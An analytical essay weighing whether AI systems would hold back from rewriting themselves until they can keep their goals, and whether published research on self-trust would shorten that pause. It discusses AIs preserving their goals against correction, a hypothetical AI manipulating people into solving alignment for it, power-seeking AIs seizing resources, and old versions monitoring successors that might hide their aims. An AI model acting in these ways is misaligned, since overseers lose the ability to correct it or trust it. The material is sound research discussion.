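Salib finds the same ranking among people. Most can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, a few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, a leading model when he was writing, could explain the argument but did not seem very good at machine learning research. He predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it. He adds that they might cooperate to keep it at that level.

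In orders 2, 5 and 6, the system never pauses, because it learns to align a successor before it sees the risk that would have given it a reason to stop. In *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement*, a 2024 podcast by Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, Salib said that a system that solved alignment first would be "off to the races" as soon as it could improve itself.

Order 4 seems to belong with these three. Salib rates its danger as low because the system has to solve both alignment and self-improvement before it has improved at all, but the same is true of order 5. In both orders, the system already knows how to align a successor when it first becomes able to build a better one, so it has no reason to hesitate. Later in the paper, Salib groups order 4 with orders 5 and 6.

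In the table, a system turns down feasible improvements only if the ability to align a successor arrives last, as in orders 1 and 3. The pause lasts from when the system can both improve itself and see the risk until it can align a successor.

### What a published solution would change

Suppose that the delivery system recognizes the risk in year 1 and can design better versions of itself from year 2. Working alone, it would need until year 7 to find out how to align them, so it pauses for five years. If human researchers publish a method in year 4, and the method works for systems of its kind, the pause lasts two years instead. If they publish it before year 1, there is no pause, and the system has moved from order 3 to order 5. The system's goals are the same in each case, but if they are wrong, the published method leaves the company three to five fewer years in which it might notice.

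Salib does not draw this conclusion. He describes AIs that acquire the three capacities on their own, and he hopes people will solve alignment first. But his reasoning doesn't depend on where the method comes from.

A comment on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, a forum post addressed partly to future AI systems, raises a similar idea. The commenter imagines an AI that finds it hard to align its successor and gets people to solve parts of the problem by disguising them as pure mathematics or theoretical computer science. The comment is about manipulation and does not suggest that people should avoid such research. But tiling research is already mostly pure mathematics, and researchers publish it without being tricked by an AI.

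The weak point in the inference is the phrase "works for systems of its kind". The tiling results assume that an agent's goal is available as a utility function, but a system of the sort Salib describes would also need a way to find its goal in its own network, or to make sure that training reproduces it. Solving self-trust alone would remove only one of these two obstacles, so the system would still have a reason to wait. The inference is more secure for a system that already has an explicit statement of its goals.

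### When better odds change the decision

The system described so far stops when it sees the risk. A system that weighs risks against benefits would behave less predictably. Suppose the delivery system values keeping its present self at 1, a successor that shares its goals at *k*, and a successor that does not at 0. If *q* is the chance that the goals survive the rewrite, then rewriting is worth *qk* on average, so the system should rewrite itself when *q* is greater than 1/*k*.

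If the new planner is 30 percent better, *k* is 1.3 and the system needs *q* to be above about 0.77. If the system estimates *q* at 0.70, rewriting is worth 0.70 × 1.3 = 0.91, so it doesn't rewrite. Suppose a solution to self-trust then lets it check the planner much more thoroughly, and *q* rises to 0.99. Rewriting is now worth 0.99 × 1.3 = 1.29, so the system goes ahead, even though the planner itself is no better than before.

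If the system can find ten such improvements in a row, their combined value is about 12.5, compared with 1 without the solution. By then there is also roughly a 10 percent chance that its goals have not survived. The system accepts this risk because the expected gain is so large, but people who depend on the system might not.

The worry is limited, however, because with the same numbers, raising *q* from 0.70 to 0.99 changes the decision only when *k* is between about 1.01 and 1.43. A planner that doubled the system's results would be worth 1.4 even when *q* is 0.70, so the system would install it without any help from researchers. On these assumptions, a lack of self-trust is a weak safeguard because it blocks modest improvements but not large ones. The reluctance argument therefore works best if ambitious rewrites are also riskier. If the planner that doubled results had only a 40 percent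 chance of keeping the goals, it would be worth 0.8, and the system would refuse it.

A successor with other goals might do worse than nothing, for instance by taking over the vans. If the system values that outcome at −1 instead of 0, *q* must be above about 0.87 before the system will install the planner that is 30 percent better.

In all these cases the system itself makes the decision. At present people would make it, so *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyzes the choice to begin recursive self-improvement as a game between parties such as companies or countries.

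### Whether easy alignment would be good news

Salib replies to a related worry, that the dangerous orders might be likely. In orders 4, 5 and 6, a system can align a successor before it can improve itself. Barring a fluke, this would require alignment to be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so if alignment were easier, they would probably be about to solve it. Salib calls this "excellent news for humanity", because people could then give existing systems the goals they intended, and those systems would pass the goals on to their successors.

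The reply is convincing if alignment is a single problem, because then any method that lets an AI align its successor also lets people align the AI. But self-trust concerns only keeping the goals a system already has. If people solved only that problem, a delivery system that had learned to pursue drivers' marks could pass that goal to its successors indefinitely, and the company would be no closer to correcting it.

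Salib considers something similar when he discusses orders 2, 5 and 6, in which alignment comes before any awareness of risk and so would have to happen without anyone trying. He says it would be bad news if a powerful AI automatically took on the values of whatever created it, because early misaligned systems might regularly produce powerful successors that shared their values. He largely sets this possibility aside because he finds it hard to think of a mechanism that would work reliably. A full solution to reflective stability would not make the transfer of values automatic, but it would provide a reliable mechanism to any system that chose to use it, so his reply does not cover the case that the worry is about.

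His reply also depends on people being able to use a solution in time. Under order 3, he thinks people would have a real chance of solving alignment first, because the AIs would be no more capable than people. In the podcast with Rozenshtein and colleagues, he said more cautiously that a system only slightly smarter than people might solve the problem faster. In that case, not publishing a method would preserve only a short pause, and people would lack the method when the pause ended.

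### Gans's model of an AI that won't seek power

Salib found only one earlier academic paper that formally examined whether AIs would have an incentive to improve themselves, Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). It models an economy with no property rights, where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. The model includes an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which starts with no power. If the AI can simply buy more power, and each increase brings in more resources than it costs, the AI will keep buying power until it can take everything.

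Gans then adds two assumptions:

- An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialized goals.
- Gaining power requires an AI that specializes in gaining power.

Under these assumptions, the paperclip AI never switches on a power-seeking AI. The power-seeker would spend everything it had on gaining more power. Once it was the stronger of the two, it would also take the paperclip AI's resources, and no one would make any paperclips. The paperclip AI can make at least some if it leaves the power-seeker off. It has no such reason to avoid research AIs, because they do not gather power themselves and it can withhold resources from them. A research AI will not switch on a power-seeker either.

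The paperclip AI might get around this by building a power-seeker whose goal is to hand over whatever it acquires. Gans replies that the power-seeker could never be certain it had gathered enough power. Because it could not undo being switched off, it would keep gathering power in case it was still needed, using resources that the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips. This is plausible for some designs, but a designer who could specify the power-seeker's goal well might also be able to make it stop.

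The AI's reluctance in this model is narrower than in Salib's argument. It applies to seeking power but not to research, so the AI could become far better at making things without ever pausing. The model therefore gives little support to the idea that a lack of self-trust slows self-improvement in general. Salib also considers the model's assumptions highly debatable, including a further assumption that the AI cannot solve alignment, and his own argument does not rely on them.

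Gans considers what would happen if the first assumption is wrong and an AI can improve itself directly instead of employing others. He asks whether the AI could then commit its later self to its original goals. He says his paper can't answer this, but that if the AI could make such a commitment, the danger would return, because it could gain power without creating a rival. Solving reflective stability would be one way to make the commitment. Gans comes closer than Salib to saying that the ability to preserve goals would make a badly designed AI more dangerous. But he wants researchers to study the question to find out how likely a catastrophe is, and he does not consider whether their work might help cause one.

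### A brake made of uncertainty

Buteau (2026), in *The Explosion Afraid of Itself*, derives a kind of reluctance from the difficulty of predicting a successor. The paper concerns agents that follow *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience. Such an agent chooses actions that minimize expected free energy, which combines risk and ambiguity. *Risk* is the gap between the outcomes the agent expects and those it prefers. *Ambiguity* is its uncertainty about what it will observe. The agent tries to avoid uncertainty even when the unknown might turn out well.

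To find out exactly how a successor would perceive the world, the agent would have to run the successor's full computation. It doesn't have the computing power to do that, so it extrapolates from its present self. For fairly small changes, the resulting ambiguity grows at least with the square of the change in perception, so doubling the change at least quadruples the minimum penalty. A series of changes in one direction is worse, because the agent judges every later version from its present self. If each rewrite moves perception by one unit, the tenth version is ten units away and has 100 times the minimum penalty of the first. The minimum penalties for all ten add up to 1 + 4 + 9 + … + 100 = 385 times the penalty for one rewrite, instead of ten times.

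Changes that leave perception alone avoid this penalty, but they can still increase risk. An agent that rewrote its preferences would expect its successor to bring about outcomes that it does not want now. Buteau's argument needs four assumptions:

- The agent judges changes to itself by the same measure as all its other actions.
- It cannot afford to simulate a successor exactly.
- Larger changes to its internal model produce larger changes in its behavior, apart from some exceptional cases.
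- The changes have effects that the agent would be able to observe.

Without the second assumption, the ambiguity penalty would have no minimum. The third is needed only for the part about risk.

Even under these assumptions, the brake weakens for an agent that expects to fail at its present goals, which Buteau calls a desperate agent. In tests on toy agents with at most 1,738 parameters, it weakened by a factor of 100 to 400. The delivery system's decision shows why something like this is reasonable. If the system is failing and its present self is worth only 0.5, it would accept a planner 30 percent better than a healthy version with only a 38 percent chance of keeping the goals, so the original 70 percent chance is more than enough. The tests measured the penalty that an agent would foresee. Buteau left for later work whether that penalty would actually lead an agent to choose smaller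 changes.

The agent's reluctance to change itself is also weakest for changes to its picture of how the world works. Many of the improvements the delivery system could get from a new planner, such as better traffic forecasts, are of this kind. Buteau regards this as an advantage because the agent can keep learning while its goals stay the same, but it is a weakness for anyone counting on reluctance to slow self-improvement. The paper also assumes that the agent starts with good goals, and Buteau acknowledges that the same reluctance would make an agent with bad goals resist correction. Current deep learning systems lack the architecture the result requires.

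Solving self-trust would probably remove only part of this restraint. It could assure the agent that a successor had the same preferences, without the agent simulating it. But the agent would still not know what the successor would observe, and the ambiguity penalty applies to that uncertainty. Of the three accounts of reluctance, Salib's gives the most support to the worry, because in it doubt about the successor's goals is the system's main reason for holding back.

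### Improvements that may not put goals at risk

A system can become more capable without retraining itself. The delivery system could run more copies of its existing planner, move to faster computers, or connect to a better map. If none of this threatens its goals, *q* is already close to 1, and solving self-trust would add almost nothing.

Salib answers that copies that start with identical goals can still cause trouble. If the system's goal is to maximize the parcels that *it* delivers, each copy will try to deliver the parcels itself. Large groups, such as companies and governments, also tend to act in ways that differ from what their members want. He accepts that faster hardware is a relatively safe improvement, but thinks it would take many complicated physical steps, perhaps including building a chip factory, and that people might notice. Speed could also change a system's goals. A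 simulated human brain running at very high speed would face different opportunities from the person it came from, and would struggle to deal with a world that seemed almost motionless.

These answers apply better to a careless system than to a careful one. A careful system could have each copy do one job and then delete itself, and it could rent computers instead of building a factory. Tools such as maps are even harder to fit into Salib's argument, because they have no goals that could drift.

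One long comment on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* disputes the argument even for deeper changes. The commenter guesses that the first AI to match a top human researcher would find it fairly easy to become much more capable while keeping its character acceptably intact. It could experiment on its own program and on the process that produced it. The best available methods would be the ones that had just produced it, so they would probably produce similar systems again. It might get a long way just by choosing better training material for itself. If this is right, the problem is easier for AIs than for people, who have never had a working example of the system they want. Another commenter reports the opposite result from a tabletop exercise, in which the misaligned AIs refused to improve themselves because they did not think they could control the results. People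 played the AIs, so the exercise is evidence of how people imagine an AI would reason.

Safe improvements could also shorten the pause that Salib predicts. A delivery system with a thousand well-behaved copies and faster computers could set them all to work on aligning its successor, and might finish in year 3 instead of year 7. A method that people published in year 4 would then make no difference to it. Such a method would matter most to a system that had used up its safe improvements, or had no access to them, and had a promising rewrite of its core reasoning that it still considered too risky to install.

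## The view that the research is needed because unstable systems would rewrite themselves anyway

A system that turns down a promising rewrite because it might lose its goals is already unusually careful. The researchers who began the work on self-trust worried about a system that would go ahead with the rewrite. It might not see the danger, or it might check the rewrite as well as it could and miss a flaw. A system in a race with others might even accept the risk knowingly. In each case it would keep rewriting itself while its goals drifted. Yudkowsky did not regard a lack of self-trust as a safeguard, because a system can keep rewriting itself without it.

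Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is the transcript of an October 2013 meeting at which Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, defended the research to skeptics. Yudkowsky said that each self-modification is a potentially critical failure. A self-modification changes the algorithms, whereas ordinary learning only adds information to them. If the delivery system introduces a mistake into its route-finding code, some vans go the wrong way until it notices and corrects the mistake. If the mistake is in the code that defines a delivery, the new version has no reason to correct it and also makes the next rewrite.

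A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's post announcing the tiling paper, compared such a system to a person who injects a drug they have just invented. The drug might cure the person's depression by making them unable to want anything, including to reverse its effect. People mostly learn which drugs are safe by watching what happens to others who take them, which isn't possible with a drug no one has taken before.

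### How small risks add up

The case for proof begins with the formula for repeated risk, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives the chance that goals survive *n* rewrites. A risk of one in a thousand looks small for a single rewrite, but it does not stay small:

| Number of rewrites | Chance that the goals survive if *p* = 0.001 | Largest *p* that would leave a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | about 1 in 1,000 |
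| 100 | 90% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 37% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 billion | effectively zero | about 1 in 100 billion |

Yudkowsky described the aim as a billion successive self-modifications with no significant independent chance of a critical failure, which corresponds to the bottom of the table. A commenter asked why an AI would need so many when people manage without them, and nobody in the discussion showed that it would. The answer matters because with only fifty rewrites at *p* = 0.001, the goals would have a 95 percent chance of surviving.

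### What testing can show

Suppose the delivery system tests a rewrite 3,000 times without a failure. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, they show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100 billion would take about 300 billion tests without a failure for every rewrite.

The difference between testing and real use is a bigger difficulty than the number of tests. Yudkowsky said at the 2013 meeting that he trusted statistical guarantees to hold exactly as stated. After a thousand successful draws from a barrel, he would happily trust the next draw from the same barrel. But running a rewrite in the real world after it has worked ten thousand times in simulation is like drawing from a different barrel. A much more capable system also has options that never came up in testing. The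 new delivery planner might pass every test because it cannot influence the drivers, then become clever enough to persuade them to mark parcels as delivered early.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, objected that statistics can do better than counting trials, because a modest number of samples can support a conclusion with extremely high confidence when a problem has enough structure. Yudkowsky replied that he would accept a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per rewrite from any method, as long as the method's assumptions were true. He doubted that anyone would find true assumptions of the kind needed.

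### What proof can and cannot guarantee

The same doubt applies to proof, because its axioms may be wrong. Yudkowsky wanted proof because its failures are not independent from one rewrite to the next, though he did not expect it to make a system absolutely safe. Suppose the delivery system approves every rewrite by proof, and there is a 5 percent chance that its axioms are wrong in a way that would ruin its goals. If nothing else can go wrong, the goals have a 95 percent chance of surviving, whether the system makes ten rewrites or a billion. Rewrites that rely on testing, with *p* at 0.001, are safer at first, but after about fifty of them the goals are less likely to have survived than with proof.

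He thought something like proof might suit certain kinds of self-modification at certain stages of development. Early on, a system rewrites itself inside a computer chip, where events are predictable enough for formal axioms to describe them well. Even chips sometimes fail, which brings back a small independent risk at each step. One remedy he mentioned is to prove that the program would still work if any single instruction went wrong. If the chance of one fault is one in a million and faults are independent, the chance of two is less than one in a trillion.

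Yudkowsky did not want proofs about every part of a system either. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, asked him about a vision module that had learned statistically from data. Yudkowsky was basically happy to include one if its learning algorithm was well understood and it did not make policy decisions. He was much more nervous about learned policies for internal self-modification. He would also accept a proof from any source, as long as a reliable checker could verify it and the source could not break out and damage the rest of the system.

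If the delivery system keeps the code that defines a delivery separate from its traffic forecasts, it can update the forecasts every hour without adding to *n* in the formula. Only changes that could affect its goals or how it approves later changes would count. This depends on the separation holding, which may be difficult to maintain in a system whose goals are spread through the same neural network as everything else it has learned.

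### Whether the risk could shrink by itself

One commenter pointed out that *p* need not stay the same. If the first rewrite has a 1 percent chance of ruining the goals, the second 0.1 percent, the third 0.01 percent and so on, the total risk stays below 2 percent forever. Another commenter doubted that independent risks could fall like this without a lot of outside help.

The first commenter is right about the mathematics, since independent risks do not have to be equal. If the risks add up to a finite total and no single rewrite is certain to fail, the goals have some chance of surviving forever. The formula assumes that the risk stays the same, so it does not show that a self-improving system must lose its goals. But anyone who expects the goals to last through many rewrites needs a reason to think that the risk will fall.

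Each version of the system should be better at checking than the one before, but it will also design more complicated successors, so its task gets harder as its skill improves. Each version also checks successors against its own current goals. If an early rewrite has changed the goal from deliveries to drivers' marks, later versions may become extremely good at protecting the changed goal.

Steinhardt proposed another way to control the total risk, using *martingales*, random processes whose expected next value equals their present value. Fallenstein, Soares's co-author on the MIRI work described earlier, spelled out how this might apply to AI:

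1. Give the system a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 is a catastrophe that can never be undone.
2. Suppose that every rewrite leaves the expected score at least as high as the current one. A rewrite may be risky, but only if the possible gains make up for the possible losses.
3. If the score starts at 0.95, its average over all the ways things could go never falls below 0.95.
4. Since no score can be higher than 1, the average can stay at 0.95 only if the score is above zero in at least 95 percent of cases.

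The system therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of never reaching catastrophe, however many rewrites it makes. Fallenstein thought that this mostly restated the problem, because it did not explain how to meet the condition in step 2. Steinhardt thought the restatement was useful because it suggested rules, such as taking a risk only when it is expected to yield information that reduces later risks. Yudkowsky could not see where the basic statistical guarantees would come from.

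The exchange weakens the case for formal proof. A series of rewrites could be safe without any step being certain, and a probabilistic theory of self-trust might provide the guarantee. The exchange does not weaken the rest of Yudkowsky's case, because a system that only tests each rewrite has no such guarantee.

### The emulated brain

Steinhardt also asked why an AI should need proofs when people predict their own and one another's behavior fairly reliably without them. Fallenstein was well placed to answer. MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013) describes her as a researcher at Bristol University who worked on mathematical models of human and animal behavior and had attended two MIRI workshops.

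She asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain. The emulation wants to become superintelligent so that it can save the world, and it wants to keep his values. It tries to make billions of mostly small changes to itself, using careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which are safe. Fallenstein expected one of two outcomes:

- The emulation makes the changes and fails, either because it ends up with very different values or because it stops working.
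- It thinks hard about how confident it needs to be in each change, realizes that ordinary reasoning cannot make it that confident, and does not make a billion changes.

Formally verified proofs were the only way she knew for a person to become confident enough about most of the changes. She said she would move toward thinking that the Löbian obstacle mattered less in practice if there were a convincing case that an emulation could safely make many changes by ordinary reasoning.

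Steinhardt answered with the example of a simple program that repeatedly chooses an action and records how well it is doing. He imagined replacing the part that chooses actions and asked for a proof that, after some point, the new version would always do better than the old one. Nobody could settle this for every possible replacement, but the system can choose replacements that are easy to analyze. It could, for example, divide all possible situations into a limited number of groups and check every way of moving between them, or it could require each replacement to come with a proof of safety.

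Fallenstein replied that this last requirement is where MIRI's work starts. Steinhardt trusts the first system because he believes that whatever it proves safe is safe. The system would need to reason the same way about its successor, but Löb's theorem prevents this. It cannot avoid the problem by analyzing every later version in detail. The 999,999th version would design the millionth, using principles that neither the first version nor its makers understand. They could trust the millionth only on the general ground that each version builds only safe successors.

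Steinhardt did not accept that the emulation captured their disagreement. He mainly objected that MIRI's argument was very abstract, and that the concrete examples he knew from AI and program verification were evidence against it. Fallenstein conceded that she could not describe a real self-rewriting AI that would run into the obstacle, since she could not describe any general AI that would work in the real world. She also did not think that ordinary human reasoning runs into the obstacle, but she claimed that it is too unreliable for billions of rewrites, and that no one had found a kind of reasoning that was both reliable enough and free of the obstacle.

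Neither persuaded the other. Steinhardt's methods could make some individual rewrites safe, and might be enough for a system that needs only a few. Fallenstein's reply is strongest for a long chain of increasingly capable successors. The exchange did not settle whether real self-improvement would look more like a few rewrites or a long chain of successors.

### Plans that have to work the first time

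Some supporters of the research make a more general argument that does not depend on billions of rewrites. People usually get complicated new things right through trial and error. But a mistake that gives a powerful system the wrong goals might leave nobody able to try again, so the first attempt has to work.

Being extremely careful may not be enough. Suppose a plan has 30 parts that must all work, and its makers estimate each has a 99.9 percent chance. They would expect the plan to work about 97 percent of the time. If they have overlooked something in three parts, and each of those really has an 80 percent chance, the plan will work only about half the time. More checking helps only if the checkers can see what the makers missed, and people with the same training and assumptions tend to overlook the same things.

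Proof is a partial remedy in mathematics and some areas of engineering. After a flaw in its Pentium chip made some divisions come out wrong, Intel adopted formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a design meets its specification. A proof can cover every case the specification describes, including cases nobody thought to test. Supporters hope for something similar for plans that involve the outside world. They would need a theory of when to rely on a simplified picture of the world, how far to trust reasoning done with limited time, and how a system can judge its own reliability. Self-trust is therefore one part of a larger project, and a proof about the delivery system's code would still do little to show whether its model of drivers was accurate.

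This argument assumes that a small mistake can do great harm. Steinhardt questioned that assumption at the 2013 meeting, pointing out that a human brain keeps working when part of it is removed and that hardly any decision depends on a single place in it. If AI systems are similar, a flawed rewrite might make a system somewhat worse at its job without giving it a dangerous new goal. Yudkowsky answered that brains are robust mainly against conditions that varied while they were evolving, and he gave high-fructose corn syrup as an example of something new. People who eat too much of it can still plan and shop well, but an appetite that kept their ancestors healthy now harms them. Which view fits AI better probably depends on the design, and neither man offered evidence from a system that had rewritten itself.

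### Whether a capable AI needs the result

In 2013, critics most often asked why anyone should work on this problem. Jonah Sinick, a mathematician, argued that AI might take any of a huge number of forms, so research based on one simple model would almost certainly be irrelevant. He also pointed out that China's economy is a self-improving system, and that it seems to keep pursuing growth without any theorem guaranteeing that it will.

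Yudkowsky replied that ideas developed for one design often carry over to others, so a wrong guess about the design can still be useful. He would also count it as progress if someone showed how an economy could build another economy while its prices stayed tied to a fixed set of basic values. He valued the Löb problem because it was precise enough for people to tell whether a proposed solution worked. He accepted that it might be a shallow problem to attack directly, and that people able to build AI might solve it as a side effect of other work. His wider concern was that existing theories handle reasoning about oneself badly, which he expected to cause goals to drift during self-modification.

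In the same discussion, he also said that nobody had claimed you needed to solve the Löb problem to build a general AI. He meant that you would need to deal with it to build a self-modifying AI whose goals were good and stayed that way. If he was right, a company that did not care about stable goals could build a powerful system without the research, and the system could then rewrite itself without it too. A solution would mainly help people who had been unwilling to proceed without one.

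Wei Dai doubted that the two could be separated. A purely proof-based agent that cannot trust its own future reasoning has trouble with any plan, because it cannot rule out that it will later prove that some disastrous action is best. It cannot even establish that staying switched on is better than shutting down at once. An AI capable of rapid self-improvement must therefore have solved some version of the problem already, and Dai asked why that solution would not also cover self-modification. On this view, the research looked more like capabilities work than safety work.

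Fallenstein answered that people evolved enough self-trust to make plans, but did not need it to be reliable enough for their goals to survive millions of rewrites. An AI project might reach a similar standard by trial and error. She thought it unlikely that an AI would have to solve the obstacle before it could get through a great many rewrites, but she described what might happen if it did. Its operators could repair it every 50,000 rewrites or so until it found its own solution. From then on it would keep whatever goals it had at that moment. In that case, the obstacle would have hindered the creation of a safe AI much more than that of a capable one. Fallenstein accepted that a clean theory of self-trust could also help people who were just trying to build general AI, and said she had some sympathy with Dai's concern.

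These arguments weaken step 1 of the worry, that a lack of self-trust holds some systems back. If systems can become powerful and rewrite themselves without solving the problem, withholding a solution will not restrain those that don't look for the danger or fail to find it. For those systems, the research might preserve good goals that would otherwise be lost.

But step 1 is about what an AI will choose to do once it exists, and Yudkowsky's reply is about what people need in order to build it. A delivery system can be built without self-trust and still understand that its next rewrite might replace its goals. If it cares enough about those goals, it may put off the rewrite until it has the result MIRI was looking for.

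Fallenstein's thought experiment contains a system like this. In the second outcome, the emulation stops because it cannot be confident that its values will survive, and formally verified proofs were the only way she knew for it to continue safely. She was explaining why a well-meaning system would need the research, and she did not conclude that the research could be dangerous. But the same reasoning would apply if the emulated brain belonged to someone who meant harm.

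## The view that the problem will be solved on the way to capable AI

Fallenstein's emulated brain stops rewriting itself because it knows of no ordinary reasoning reliable enough to justify continuing. Paul Christiano doubts that a capable AI would stay stuck for long. In his essay on Arbital, he argues that anyone who builds an AI that reasons as well as people do will probably have solved the problem along the way, and that people can safely leave whatever remains to the AI. The essay does not cover the possible dangers of research on self-trust, but if Christiano is right, such research does little good or harm, because the problem would be solved anyway.

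### A successor's value as an ordinary estimate

Christiano imagines an AI system, A, that shares our values and can estimate any quantity as well as we can. A is considering whether to build another system, B:

1. A's goal gives every outcome a score, *U*.
2. How high *U* will be if B exists is a question of fact, like how long a drive will take.
3. A is as good as people at such questions, so its estimate will not be predictably too high or too low.
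4. If B also pursues *U*, A will correctly see that B's existence tends to be good.
5. A therefore gives B the right weight in its decisions and needs no special theory of successors.

The delivery company judges a new driver in much the same way. It estimates how many parcels will arrive, though it cannot list the turns the driver will take and does not ask for a proof that the driver reasons soundly.

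The argument depends mostly on step 3, and an estimate can be right on average but still not be very useful. Suppose half of all candidate planners would keep the delivery system's goal, and the system gives each one a 50 percent chance of doing so. Its estimates are unbiased but don't help it choose. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe a more extreme case. A reasoner gives a statement a 50 percent chance of being true and is certain that it will later work out the answer and then believe the opposite. Its expected later belief is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1, or 50 percent, the same as its current belief, yet it does not trust its later self at all.

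Christiano therefore needs A to judge successors well, not just without bias. He assumes that A does this as well as people do. People may not do it very well, since they have never had to judge a machine smarter than themselves. But if A judges as well as they do, they lose nothing by leaving the judgment to A.

### Trust from a track record

Christiano points out that people don't reason from an axiom that their own conclusions are true. They trust themselves as far as experience has shown them to be trustworthy. He thinks an agent should treat its own judgments like those of wise peers, as often strong evidence that new considerations can overturn. His example is the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50 percent probability". If he learns that he gives it 49 percent, he has learned that it is true, so he changes his mind. Self-reference causes no special trouble here, because he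 isn't committed to believing whatever he concludes.

Logical induction, a framework for reasoners who have not yet worked out everything that follows from what they know, later gave this idea some mathematical support. Garrabrant and colleagues compare such a reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. In their account, Hardy verifies enough of the formulas to start trusting the later ones, even when their proofs are too long for him to check.

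A logical inductor also comes to trust its own later beliefs. *Logical Induction* (2016) gives a rough version of the theorem. If the inductor is asked how likely a statement is, given that it will later consider the statement more than 95 percent likely, its answer will be at least 95 percent, even if it now considers the statement unlikely. This trust follows from the requirement that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from the inductor, not from an added axiom.

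The theorem allows for sentences like Christiano's, such as "my later self will give this sentence a probability below 50 percent". If the reasoner supposes that its later self will give exactly 50 percent, it can see that the sentence is false and gives it a "very low" probability. If it supposes only that the later figure will be extremely close to 50 percent, it gives the sentence a probability of "roughly 50 percent".

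This is good evidence that self-trust does not need an axiom, but weaker evidence that a real system would trust itself soon enough. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their results hold only in the limit or after a long time, with poor bounds on how long. Their reasoner also uses its resources inefficiently and makes no decisions.

Christiano uses a similar idea to answer another worry, that if an AI's makers leave out a valid pattern of reasoning, the omission might be permanent. The AI would treat that pattern as an error and build successors that reject it too. Christiano replies that an AI that aims to predict well will adopt whatever patterns lead to correct predictions, and that it can learn the laws of arithmetic this way, just as it learns laws of nature.

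Yudkowsky accepted something close to this for beliefs in the 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy. An AI that thinks things fall upward will either notice its mistake or stop working, because "reality bites back". He did not think values get corrected in the same way. If a tenth of an AI's utility function changes, the AI will not encounter anything in the world that shows the change was wrong. Christiano's reply therefore applies better to a system's reasoning than to its goals.

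### Ten changes or a thousand

Yudkowsky wanted goals to survive a billion rewrites, a number Christiano thinks is misleading. He considers 30 percent a fairly small improvement for a significant software change, but ten such improvements would make a system nearly 14 times as capable (1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8). Once AI does most of the work of designing AI, a system that capable can redo whatever people worked out beforehand. He thinks bugs are not catastrophic before then. On this view, research done today would have to cover only tens of rewrites.

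The formula for repeated risk shows how much this matters:

| Chance that one change ruins the goals | Chance of ruin after 10 changes | Chance of ruin after 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | more than 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | practically certain |

However, the number of changes depends on their size. Reaching the same factor of 13.8 in steps of 1 percent takes 264 changes, and if each carries a 0.1 percent risk, the chance of ruin is about 23 percent. Christiano proposes saving up small changes and installing them together once they add up to 30 percent. Just before each installation, the system works at 1/1.3, or 77 percent, of the speed it could have reached by installing changes immediately. The loss of speed is therefore never more than about 23 percent, and it averages roughly half that.

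Batching by itself does not reduce the risk. If a batch contains 100 changes, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of ruining the goals, the batch has a 9.5 percent chance of ruining them. Ten such batches bring the total back to 63 percent, the same as for a thousand separate changes. Christiano denies that the risks are independent. He notes that normal software releases also contain many small features, and that the failures of related changes tend to occur together. If one misunderstanding would spoil all hundred changes or none of them, the batch is not much riskier than a single change.

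Batches also make careful checking practical, which is the better argument for them. Testing each new version for a month would take ten months for ten versions and 83 years for a thousand.

Trust based on experience is harder to establish when a system makes only a few large changes. After ten successful rewrites in a row, one can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 26 percent. The system would have to build most of its record on smaller changes or in tests, and Yudkowsky objected to tests because success in one setting may not carry over to another.

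The argument persuaded at least one person at MIRI. In *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Fallenstein (2014) wrote that she had not considered it before and now agreed with it, given a suitable first system. Ten improvements of 30 percent would make that system 13 times better, and twenty would make it 190 times better. She still did not think the scheme reliable enough for an entire intelligence explosion, which would involve a long run of much more radical changes. But she thought the improved system could be much better than people at inventing a method that was reliable enough. On this plan, the first AIs would work out how to make any later long chain of rewrites safe.

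### Whether old versions can watch new ones

The ten changes still have to go well. Christiano mainly worries about one kind of mistake, in which the new version behaves almost exactly as intended but aims at something slightly different, and so has a reason to hide the difference. He thinks this is much easier to avoid than bugs in general. A programming error rarely rewrites a program in a subtle and harmful way unless an attacker is looking for an error that will, and AI design normally involves no attacker.

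He also expects the old version to help, since it can keep running and monitor its successor at work. Even a decision about when to deceive presumably results from some calculation, which the old version can monitor. An unforeseen situation is unlikely to defeat several monitoring systems at once. When an improvement is small, the old version is nearly as capable as the new one, so it can evaluate the new version's arguments and finished work.

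Judging from trained neural networks, the dangerous kind of mistake seems more common than this suggests. The AI in Salib's example did well throughout training, but it had learned to collect keys when its makers wanted it to open chests. It was not hiding anything, and the researchers saw the problem as soon as they changed the game. The experiment is evidence against Christiano's view of how easily goals go wrong, but it does not show that a watcher would miss the error. Nor does it show what would happen with a system that understood it was being watched and expected to be switched off.

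Fallenstein added a condition that Christiano had not mentioned. The first system must have a clean design that both its makers and the system itself understand. Otherwise, she did not think the monitors could rule out that the successor was pursuing a goal unknown to the first system. A delivery system whose goal is spread across billions of numbers in a neural network would not meet this condition today.

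### Careful developers and careless ones

Christiano takes more seriously the possibility that caution slows development. A careful AI might correctly conclude that it should not make any risky changes, while competitors who let their systems' values drift would pull ahead. Research done in advance could save the careful developers some time.

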